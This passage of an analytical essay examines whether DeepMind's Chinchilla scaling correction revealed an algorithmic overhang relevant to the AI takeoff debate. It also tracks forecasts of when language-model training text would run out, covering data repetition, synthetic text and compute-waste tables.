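If the refit had confirmed a tenfold or greater saving in the compute needed to match Gopher's result, it would have been the kind of case Christiano had said would count against him, with rivals working at the same time and a clean comparison of training compute. A gain of 1.2 times would not have counted against Yudkowsky in the same way, because his view allows large jumps but doesn't require them.

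The date matters almost as much. By Christiano's standard, a factor of 2.4 from a better split of compute between parameters and data would be unremarkable at any time. A factor of five would mean much more in 2026 than it did in 2022, because on his account laboratories spending far larger sums should by then have found any mistake that easy to correct.

It would also have helped to know the gain on work people pay for. Christiano had discounted RETRO's saving partly because it concerned text prediction, and the same objection applies to every ratio calculated here. Chinchilla's better exam scores suggest that its advantage carried over to other tasks, but estimating a compute saving from those scores would require training a series of models the old way at several budgets and testing them on the same exams.

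Even a large and well-measured jump would have been ambiguous evidence about future progress. Matt Goldenberg, another commenter on Nardo's post, pointed out that such a discovery is evidence that large improvements exist but also leaves one fewer to find. Which effect is stronger depends on how many improvements one thought there were to begin with. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's expectation of many undiscovered techniques will see Chinchilla as one of many, while someone who shares Christiano's view will see a young industry correcting one of its last easily fixed mistakes.

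A record of many such improvements would be more informative than any one of them, because it would show whether Chinchilla stands out from others made around the same time. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in the rate of progress at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. Their data can't distinguish shorter periods or isolate single innovations.

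## Whether Chinchilla revealed an algorithmic overhang

For two years, laboratories could have trained better language models on the hardware they owned. This fits the definition of an algorithmic overhang, since the better method was within reach. The harder questions for the takeoff dispute are how large such an overhang can grow before somebody notices it, and whether finding one is a reason to expect others.

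### How an overlooked idea becomes a jump

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part in the 2021 conversations, described in 2020 how an overhang could form. Christiano had answered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans by arguing that developers, unlike evolution, will select for usefulness. Ngo doubted that this would be enough, because developers can share a goal and still overlook a simple idea, either because nobody thinks of it or because the field dismisses it, as it dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. He put only about a 30% probability on the claim that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. An overhang builds while they miss such a change, and progress jumps when they find it.

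The size of the jump depends on how ideas and compute interact. If they are substitutes, growing compute makes up for the missing idea and progress stays smooth. If they are complements, an idea helps more when there is more compute to use it with, so a late discovery causes a bigger jump than an early one. Ngo guessed that ideas and compute in AI had moved from being substitutes towards being complements. He considered all this tentative, and said that writing it down had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

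Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, found it odd that less capable researchers would produce more discontinuities. He thought better understanding would let people find more fundamental insights, and that nuclear weapons were an example. Ngo replied that people are clever enough to find such insights when they look in the right direction, but will spend long periods looking in the wrong one. Language-model developers did something close to this between 2020 and 2022, when they competed to build larger models but barely changed the amount of text they trained them on.

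### Whether transformers ended an overhang

In 2021 Christiano declined to count the transformer as a large jump, and Gwern Branwen objected. Branwen had hardly ever seen a recurrent network with more than 100 million parameters, and a graph in OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper shows that recurrent networks gain little beyond that size. A study of speech models found that transformers were about twice as efficient in the range it tested and had a steeper scaling curve. Branwen argued that without the transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen poor results and stopped. Compute would have kept getting cheaper, so the overhang would have grown until someone found the better design.

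Christiano answered that nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers were already combining recurrent networks with attention, the transformer's central mechanism, before the transformer appeared. He was more interested in the transformer's actual effect than in a world where this work had somehow stopped.

He agreed that there would be a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one, if researchers were using methods that stall at 10²⁵ FLOP while research on general AI ran at 10³⁰ FLOP, and a new method gave a speedup of more than ten times. He didn't expect this, because he thought fields become more efficient and smoother as they grow. He also considered a case in which AI research uses only a small share of the world's compute, so that a modest improvement sets off a very rapid expansion. He expected most of that expansion to have happened by the time general AI is close.

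Christiano set this condition before Chinchilla appeared, so applying it to the 2022 result extends what he wrote. Unlike recurrent networks, which stalled, models trained by the 2020 rule kept improving with compute, though more slowly than they could have. The rule does resemble his case in that it was tested at a much smaller scale than the one at which it was used. OpenAI derived it from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and laboratories relied on it for models more than a hundred times larger.

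### How the waste grows with compute

The table shows the error at six increasing compute budgets, calculated with the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. Waste means the compute a model uses divided by the least compute that would reach the same loss. The last column repeats the calculation with the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024.

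| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Tokens under the 2020 rule | Waste, printed coefficients | Waste, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 40 billion | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 140 billion | 18 | 7.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 6.4 trillion | 260 billion | 46 | 17 |

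With the printed coefficients, the waste passes Christiano's factor of ten at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. With the refit, it does so at about 2 × 10²⁴. The correction saves a larger factor as compute grows, so the two are complements in Ngo's terms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, each year of delay between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would have raised the waste by another 60% to 80%.

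These figures depend on how one reconstructs the 2020 rule. Hoffmann and colleagues read it as recommending 4.7 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP, not 7.7 billion. Using their figure would lower the waste at that budget from 1.8 to 1.3. Kaplan and colleagues also expected their law to break down around 10²⁴ FLOP, so the bottom rows describe laboratories that kept following the law despite that warning.

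Laboratories did not follow the rule that far. By spring 2022, a model on Nardo's fitted trend line, which runs between the two rules, would have had about 50 billion parameters and been trained on about 250 billion tokens. Its waste is 1.7 with the printed coefficients and 1.2 with the refit, compared with 6.6 and 3.6 under the 2020 rule for the same compute.

The largest models were further from the optimum than the trend line was. By the printed formula, GPT-3 used 3.0 times the compute it needed and Megatron-Turing NLG used 6.3 times, with Gopher in between. The refit lowers these figures to 1.6 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for Megatron-Turing NLG. So an overhang built up at the frontier as budgets rose, roughly doubling in under two years, but it was still well below Christiano's factor of ten when DeepMind found it.

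The strongest reason for calling this an overhang is that little prevented laboratories from using it. The gain needed no new chips or architecture, and the 2020 law discouraged the long training runs that would have exposed it. But a laboratory can correct its split between model size and training data only once. After that, the measured gain over the 2020 rule keeps rising as models get larger, even though the method stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger models of one modern design. The series shows efficiency growing about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, the older recurrent networks, but no growth when measured against an ordinary transformer.

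In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives two reasons for the delay: the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and testing for it was expensive. The table supports the first reason, because following the rule at 10²⁰ FLOP takes only 10% to 20% more compute. The second is weaker, since Porian and colleagues later found the right exponent with small models.

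An error of this kind can also last only so long. Forethought points out that an improvement whose value grows with compute also becomes easier to notice, because at large scale even a crude version beats a well-tuned alternative. A laboratory that spent 10²⁵ FLOP on a 6.4-trillion-parameter model would have lost to a competitor that used a tenth of the compute and split it better between parameters and data. An overhang could reach the size Christiano described only if every competitor kept making the same mistake, and Google had already moved partly away from the 2020 rule with PaLM.

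### Untied shoelaces

One question in the comments on Nardo's post was whether finding one hidden gain makes others more likely. Felix Hofstätter, a reader, suggested that Chinchilla might push advanced AI further into the future. If training text runs short, progress will depend on new ideas for learning from less of it, which are harder to count on than growing budgets.

Nardo answered with an analogy. A friend is running a marathon and reaches halfway in an hour and a half, so you expect her to finish in four hours. Then you hear that she has been running with her shoelaces untied. You should now expect her to finish sooner, because her time so far is more impressive than it looked and she may stop to tie them. Nardo argued that, similarly, people already impressed by language models should expect more of them after learning that the models have a flaw.

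The flaw Nardo had in mind was the amount of text models needed, not the poor split of compute between parameters and text. Under the 2020 law, better models mainly needed more parameters. The human brain has far more of those than any language model had, so it doesn't suggest that models could manage with fewer. Under Chinchilla's law, better models mainly needed more text, and people learn from much less text than models do. Nardo assumed 100,000 words a day for 50 years, which at two tokens a word is about 3.7 billion tokens. Chinchilla trained on nearly 400 times as many.

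Another reader, Paradiddle, called the analogy misleading. A runner knows how to tie her shoes, but nobody knew how to make models learn from as little text as people do, and research programmes can stall for long periods until someone has an insight. This is a good objection to the part of the argument about learning from less text. It doesn't apply to the split between parameters and tokens, because the paper that found the fault also gave the remedy. The analogy fits that correction well, but the correction has already been made, and it is little help in predicting when anyone will solve the harder problem of learning from less text.

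Matt Goldenberg's point, that each such discovery also leaves one fewer to find, applies to both. In a simple model, how many more gains you should expect after a discovery depends on what you believed before it. If you know how many hidden gains there are, each discovery lowers the number left by one. If they are scattered at random at a known average rate, finding one doesn't change your estimate of how many are left. A discovery should make you expect more only if you are unsure of the rate. Someone who had been confident that competition leaves no easy gains should therefore have learned the most from Chinchilla, and someone who already expected many should have learned little. The number of comparable gains in the historical record is better evidence than either of these prior beliefs.

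### Chinchilla's share of past progress

Ho and colleagues estimated how large such gains have been in total. They collected results for about 230 language models on three standard text datasets and fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which parameters and tokens count for more each year. After comparing about 90 variants of the formula, they concluded that progress in methods between 2014 and 2023 was worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period.

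Because gains multiply, they calculate an innovation's share of this total by dividing the logarithm of its gain by the logarithm of the total. The transformer's gain, a factor of about 7, has a share of roughly 20%. The same calculation gives Chinchilla between 6% and 14%, based on their own estimates of its gain.

That percentage is less reliable than it looks. About 80% of the models whose compute they know used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. As they point out, the 2020 law and Chinchilla's are hard to tell apart in that range, so their data could show little of the correction's effect. They also never directly observed a 22,000-fold gain, and a later analysis that Gundlach and colleagues cite suggests that selection bias may have inflated such estimates about tenfold.

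Gundlach and colleagues worked from experiments instead. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. All the changes together, including the one from LSTM to transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. The gains measured in these small experiments therefore account for very little of the factor of 22,000.

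They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the gap between them widened from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the budget of a notable 2023 model, they put the total gain since 2012 at about 3,360 times. This is the product of 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers trained by the 2020 rule, 3.7 for Chinchilla's correction and about 2.6 for everything else. The estimate of Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times as large, and better data, better tokenization or many small innovations might explain the difference.

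Chinchilla's 16% share of this total was calculated from the printed coefficients, not measured. With the refitted coefficients, the factor at that budget falls from 3.7 to 2.4 and the share falls to about 11%. The transformer's share rises by the same amount, because the experiments determine only the product of the two factors. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that nobody knows which recipe many of the historical models followed.

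On this evidence, gains that grow with scale are rare. The reconstruction contains only two in eleven years, and Chinchilla's is much smaller than the other. That gives little reason to expect many similar mistakes left to correct, though the count covers only published methods up to 2023 and may have missed mixtures of experts. Forethought notes that Gundlach and colleagues credit mixtures of experts with a constant twofold gain, whereas one other study estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, another estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the gain grows with compute.

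### The 2026 dispute over the rate of progress

Byrnes went further in February 2026. He thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have raised training efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. In his view, developers generally kept their settings close to optimal, and Chinchilla was the one exception. He considers the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found mostly an artefact of their method, which would show continuing algorithmic progress even if a laboratory switched to transformers once and then only built larger ones.

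Byrnes also rejects an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He suspects double counting. When a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it uses may fall from 60% to 40%, and engineers then work to raise it again. Counting the new chips as a gain in compute and the recovered capacity as a gain in software counts the same thing twice.

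As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, so the price fell 600-fold in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and engineering for particular chips 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

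One reader replied that the six innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested leave out more than 40 others, including a newer optimizer that alone is worth a factor of two. The reader also compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gopher's family reached a given score with about a tenth of the compute that the Cerebras-GPT family needed, although Cerebras trained its models two years later and at Chinchilla's ratio. Byrnes thought the most likely cause was the training data, since DeepMind's had about 20 times more text from books. Whatever the cause, its effect was several times larger than the gain from Chinchilla's ratio, so Chinchilla's correction looks like one modest advantage among several.

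A reader of the earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected to its categories, arguing that training on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers should also count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a much larger one that lacks it. Counting this training would raise the total well above Byrnes's figure, but the total would then measure performance on tasks rather than the loss, which is where Chinchilla's gain lies.

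MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives much higher estimates. It finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages. A comment on the LessWrong copy attributes this mainly to a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Measuring from a wasteful model makes later progress look fast, and so does measuring Chinchilla against a strict reading of the 2020 rule.

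Byrnes cares about the rate because of an older dispute. One school, which he loosely associates with Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem soon come close to the best possible efficiency for their data and hardware. The other expects a huge number of improvements that will take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks language models weakly support the first school, but he draws a conclusion from this that Christiano would not. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models one day, and if researchers approach the best possible efficiency quickly, that new kind will soon go from weak to extremely capable. So the rarity of mistakes like the one Chinchilla corrected can support either sudden or gradual takeoff, depending on whether one expects such a replacement.

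### AI that improves its own software

Compute-centric models of takeoff forecast AI progress from the growth of computing power and software efficiency. Tom Davidson's model measures every system by its effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. He estimates that an AI that could do all human work would need between ten and a billion times the effective compute of one that could do a fifth of it, most probably around ten thousand times.

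In the model, progress speeds up sharply once AI can do research. In one of Davidson's worked examples, 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that by the time AI matches human researchers, a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. The chips that trained such an AI could then run about 100 million copies of it, which would finish that work in about a month. How far this holds depends on bottlenecks, such as experiments that take months regardless of the number of researchers.

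Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would increase a million-fold in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. That is about 45 times the gain Ho and colleagues estimated for 2014 to 2023.

Gains that grow with scale are a problem for any forecast of this kind, because a single figure for effective compute is accurate only if a software improvement is worth the same at every budget. Chinchilla's correction multiplies effective compute by at most 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by at least 17 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Forethought illustrates the problem with an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as budgets actually grew, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, with nearly all of that coming from the transformer. The doubling time was about 7 months with growing budgets and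 about 13 months with a constant one. An AI that had to improve its software on a fixed stock of chips would do so at the slower rate, unless it was much better at finding ideas than people have been.

Forethought also acknowledges a possible counterargument. If each level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, past progress is a poor guide to what remains. Researchers with 10³² FLOP might find many algorithms that nobody could have found with 10²⁷, and AI systems that began their research at 10³² could work through them quickly.

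Much then depends on whether small experiments can reveal gains that appear only at large scale. Henry Josephson, who led the University of Chicago survey that Epoch AI published, thinks access to large amounts of compute is a major advantage. Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest ones. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Chinchilla supports Davidson, since DeepMind predicted the better split from runs with less than a hundredth of Gopher's compute. But OpenAI had also extrapolated from small runs and reached the wrong split. An automated researcher that couldn't train a large model could have reached either answer, and would have had no model like Chinchilla to test which was right.

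*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines how unused efficiency affects the speed of takeoff. In its model, takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, which can come from spending, better chips or better software. The more of it comes from spending, the more software improvement is left when takeoff starts, and AI researchers use up what is left fastest. Tripling the growth rate of investment before takeoff roughly doubles the maximum speed of takeoff, though the numbers are only illustrative.

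Language models between 2020 and 2022 fit the first half of this account, because spending rose quickly while an easy software gain went unused. But in the model, the remaining software gains are a fixed pool, whereas the gain from Chinchilla's correction grew with every increase in compute. Leaving such an error in place would therefore be more dangerous than the model implies. DeepMind corrected the error at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, years before AI systems did much of the laboratories' research, so a later takeoff could not draw on that gain.

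## Whether training text would run out

Running out of text was hardly a concern under the 2020 rule, which put most new compute into parameters. Chinchilla's rule asks for about three times as much text with every tenfold increase in compute. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) calculated that a model the size of Megatron-Turing NLG would need 11 trillion tokens under this rule, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Microsoft and NVIDIA had trained the original on 270 billion tokens. In 2022 nobody knew whether 11 trillion tokens of usable text existed.

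### Which term of the formula was larger

The blogger nostalgebraist raised the problem in a July 2022 LessWrong post, *chinchilla's wild implications*. He split DeepMind's loss formula into its terms and compared them for Gopher and Chinchilla. The table's first two rows repeat his comparison, and the other two use the 2024 refit.

| Model and coefficients | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Unavoidable loss | Total |
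|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, printed | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, printed | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.69 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, refit | 0.050 | 0.132 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.82 | 1.98 |

By the published formula, unlimited text would lower Gopher's loss to 1.74, but unlimited parameters would lower it only to 1.94. nostalgebraist concluded that text was now the limiting input, and that nobody had a reason to build models with 500 billion or more parameters while more text was available. A laboratory that can afford more chips is still limited by how much text exists.

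The refit supports him on Gopher but not on Chinchilla. With the printed coefficients, doubling Chinchilla's text would lower its loss by 0.029, and doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.018. With the refit, either change would lower the loss by about 0.017. Once a laboratory has adopted the better split, text is no more valuable than parameters. Text is still harder to get, because the rule requires both to grow.

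### What he could find out about the supply

nostalgebraist also tried to work out how much text was available, and mostly failed. Developers described their web collections so vaguely that an outsider couldn't tell whether they had used most of the good pages or a small sample. Nardo credits him with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. According to Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, his estimate left room for a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla.

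He was more pessimistic about specialised domains, especially code. He thought the public supply of code was tiny compared with what a model could use. Villalobos and colleagues later estimated that GitHub, the main public store of code, held the equivalent of 320 billion to 4.2 trillion words. The low end is well under the 1.4 trillion tokens DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

Code turned out to be one of the best-supplied domains, for reasons a token count doesn't capture. *AI三大投入中，普通企业只有一张牌* (刘 and 段, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, points out that a computer can check whether a program compiles and passes its tests, so developers can let a model write new code and keep what works. Public repositories also record how programmers arrived at a solution, which medical records and legal files rarely do. Nardo had anticipated part of this argument in 2022, predicting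 faster progress in elementary mathematics than in high-school biology because a computer can generate endless exercises only for mathematics.

### December 2023 and May 2025

Nardo estimated when the amount of training text would reach the cap of 3.2 trillion tokens. In his data, it had grown about 2.3-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach the cap in May 2025. If laboratories switched to Chinchilla's rule in April 2022, their text would grow 2.8-fold a year and reach the cap in December 2023. All further compute would then have to go into parameters, so within two years of adopting a rule that favored smaller models, laboratories would be enlarging their models faster than before.

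Training sets kept growing past both dates. The 2024 revision of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues lists about 4 trillion tokens for Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, which was already more than the supposed total. It lists 12 trillion for Databricks's DBRX and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3, both released in spring 2024. Without the cap, Nardo's line would have reached about 4.4 trillion by then. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for an American open model. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger of them.

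Without the cap, Nardo's projection reaches 33 trillion tokens in spring 2026, so his growth rate was reasonable and the cap was the mistake. But these token counts overstate how much human writing the models were trained on, because they can include repeated passages and text written by other models.

### How the estimate of the stock grew

In 2022 Epoch, the research group now called Epoch AI, cited nostalgebraist's post as background to its own estimate. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, and the largest training sets already held about 2 trillion. The stock grew by 4% to 5% a year and training sets by more than 50%. Their median date for using up the high-quality text was early 2024 when they extrapolated from compute and mid-2024 when they extrapolated from past training sets. For lower-quality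 text, the dates were 2040 and 2032, respectively.

The result depended largely on the supply of books, scientific papers and code. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much of each existed and assumed that together they made up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they did in the collections of the time. Web text could fill only the remaining share, so a shortage of books limited how much of it counted.

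In 2024 Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* raised the estimated stock of training text from 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A 2023 finding had shown that carefully filtered web pages can beat curated collections, so web text no longer had to stay in proportion to books. This multiplied the high-quality stock by five. Muennighoff and colleagues had also found that models can learn from the same text several times, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together these two changes give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, which explains most of the revision.

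The new estimate is that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Nardo's line reaches 300 trillion tokens in May 2028, so the two forecasts agree when they use the same cap. Overtraining brings the date forward because it uses more text for the same compute. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that ratio.

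With growth this fast, even a large new source of text would not last long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social platforms could bring the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would use much of this text, because of privacy concerns and because the companies that hold it compete with each other.

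### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure what repeated text is worth. One of their larger models made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion. They fitted the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

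where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much. The constant R* came out at about 15. The table gives D′ as a multiple of U.

| Passes | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Four passes over the same text would have moved Nardo's date from December 2023 to about April 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code helped as much as having up to twice as many tokens, even on tests of ordinary language, so text from one domain can partly make up for a shortage in another.

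The formula never predicts that repetition will do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that after enough passes the loss rises again because the model overfits, learning particular passages at the expense of general patterns. They kept Chinchilla's formula, counted repeated tokens in full and added a penalty of P × R × N / U, where P is a constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty is therefore largest for large models trained on small collections.

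To compare the laws, they trained the model that each law predicted to be best given 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' law, that was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data, which reached a perplexity of 19.3. Under the new law, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached 17.7.

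Chai and Xiong found nearly the same penalty in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (September 2026). In their runs, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about five passes with about 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300. They also explained why earlier studies had disagreed about large models. The best number of passes falls from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion if the collection stays the same, but it barely changes if the collection grows along with the model.

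This matters for the forecasts because in a real shortage models would grow while the supply of text did not, and repetition would become less useful just as laboratories came to depend on it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reach a similar conclusion from a different formula. They predict that four passes over the text are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters trained at Chinchilla's ratio, and that larger models should make fewer. But their models had at most 600 million parameters, and they disagree with Chai and Xiong about whether more text per parameter makes repetition more or less useful. Chai and Xiong have the better evidence on that point because they compared each repeated run with a measured run on fresh text. Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a fitted curve, where a small error in the loss becomes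 a large error in the value of a token.

### Unlimited compute and a fixed library

A laboratory that has run out of text but still has spare chips faces a different problem from the one DeepMind solved. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that compute for training quadruples each year while web text grows by 3%. They therefore fixed the text at 200 million tokens and asked how far the loss could fall with unlimited compute.

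The usual methods, more passes over the data and more parameters, soon led to overfitting, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Kim and colleagues then raised the weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling the parameters towards zero. The best value was up to 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models kept improving, towards an estimated loss of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size.

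Training several models separately and averaging their predictions did better still. The average of three 300-million-parameter models beat that limit. All the methods combined reached a loss that the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the improvement. In a test on mathematical text, averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard method trained on 73 billion.

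It is uncertain how much of this applies to the largest models. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves imply that the fivefold saving persists with more text, but DeepSeek's training set is more than 150,000 times the size of their main one. The 2020 scaling law failed over a much shorter extrapolation. Lovelace and colleagues do confirm that one part of the method, strong weight decay, helps on different text, where it cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

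### Text written by models

ESRogs, a reader of Nardo's post, predicted in 2022 that developers would get around the limit by having models write training text and checking it before use. The simplest version is rephrasing, in which one model rewrites web pages in a new style to train another. Qin and colleagues cite one earlier study in which rephrased text made training about three times faster, and another that found gains of five to ten times when about 30% of the training mixture was rephrased.

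The gains are smaller when measured by how much text they save. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that simple rephrasing made each page as useful for training as 1.48 pages. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this to 1.64, and lengthening the page with added explanations raised it to 1.80.

Qin and colleagues predict that rephrasing training text stops helping once models reach 7 billion parameters. Arcee nevertheless trained Trinity Large, which has 400 billion total parameters, on a mixture of web and synthetic text. The prediction and Arcee's decision may be compatible, because Qin and colleagues rephrased text with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, and a large model may have little to learn from it. A stronger model can add knowledge that the original page lacked, but that knowledge must have come from the text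 it was trained on.

Checking makes synthetic text dependable. 刘 and 段 argue that synthetic text multiplies ability in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the result, but often multiplies noise elsewhere. Unchecked machine-generated text also spreads across the web and makes human writing harder to find. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of the training data for V4, according to The Decoder.

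### The supply in late 2026

In October 2026 the standard forecast for when training text would run out was still Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, quotes it and describes a business in expert-made training data that has since grown up. One supplier, Snorkel AI, increased its revenue 18-fold and tripled its value to more than $3.5 billion within a year.

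Researchers disagree about how near the limit is. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that the next generation of models will need 100 times the compute and ten times the text, and that the available text will cover only about 10% of this need. That assumes laboratories already use nearly all of it. By Epoch AI's estimate, the effective stock is about nine times DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, so a tenfold increase would still be possible but would roughly exhaust it. The estimates differ mostly because of how much of the ordinary web they count as good enough to train on, and how many times a model can usefully be trained on it.

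Languages other than English reach the limit sooner. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the world's web content and that Beijing plans to build national training collections by 2028. If Chinese has the same share of Epoch AI's estimated stock of text, that would be about 4 trillion tokens, roughly what Google used for PaLM 2. DeepSeek's totals suggest that Chinese developers can make up part of the shortfall with English text and code.

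The limit on text also turned out to depend on how much companies would pay for it. Nardo's calculation treated text as free up to 3.2 trillion tokens and unobtainable beyond that, though he expected the real cost to rise more gradually. 刘 and 段 report that by 2026 Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for its discussions, and OpenAI had agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years. Both companies spend far more on chips. Nardo had also expected companies with large private stores of text, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, to have an advantage over OpenAI. That advantage is smaller when companies without such stores can buy access to them.

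### Scarcity as a brake

People in the takeoff dispute have drawn two opposite conclusions from the possible shortage. One is that AI progress might slow when text runs out, as Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2022 and Hofstätter concluded from Nardo's post. The reasoning is that if the largest models improve mainly through scale, and scaling requires more text, then progress should slow well before AI can transform the economy.

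So far, a shortage of text has not slowed scaling when predicted. Training sets have grown to about ten times what was once thought to be all the text available. Constantin (November 2026) wrote in *Stanford AI100 report* that, according to Stanford's long-running study of AI, scaling is hitting limits. But scaling also needs chips, power and money, so a slowdown wouldn't by itself show that a lack of text was the cause.

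A shortage would also set in gradually. A laboratory with a fixed amount of text can still add parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that this could match the effect of up to 100 times more compute. The Chinchilla formula gives a slightly lower figure. At the compute-optimal split between parameters and text, limited text accounts for about half of the avoidable loss, and unlimited parameters would remove the other half. Optimal training on plentiful text would need about 50 times the compute to reach the same loss, with either the printed coefficients or the refit. If compute grows fourfold each year, that is less than three years of progress, and each addition of parameters would help less than the one before.

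A shortage of training text gives gradualists only limited support. A slowly tightening limit slows progress and keeps it smooth, but their view rests on many teams having already found the easy improvements, and a shortage of text is not evidence for or against that. Progress could also be slow for several years and then jump suddenly.

### Scarcity as a reason to expect a jump

On the opposite reading, if compute keeps growing while text does not, laboratories will accumulate computing power that they can't use well. A method that learns more from each token would then let them use all of it effectively at once. This is an algorithmic overhang of the kind Ngo described, in which ideas and compute are complements.

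The possible jump is large because parameters and tokens grow together under Chinchilla's rule. If a method makes text as useful as five times the amount, the optimal model is also five times as large, and the result matches an ordinary run with 25 times the compute. The 5.17-fold saving that Kim and colleagues measured would be equivalent to about 27 times the compute, far above Christiano's factor of four.

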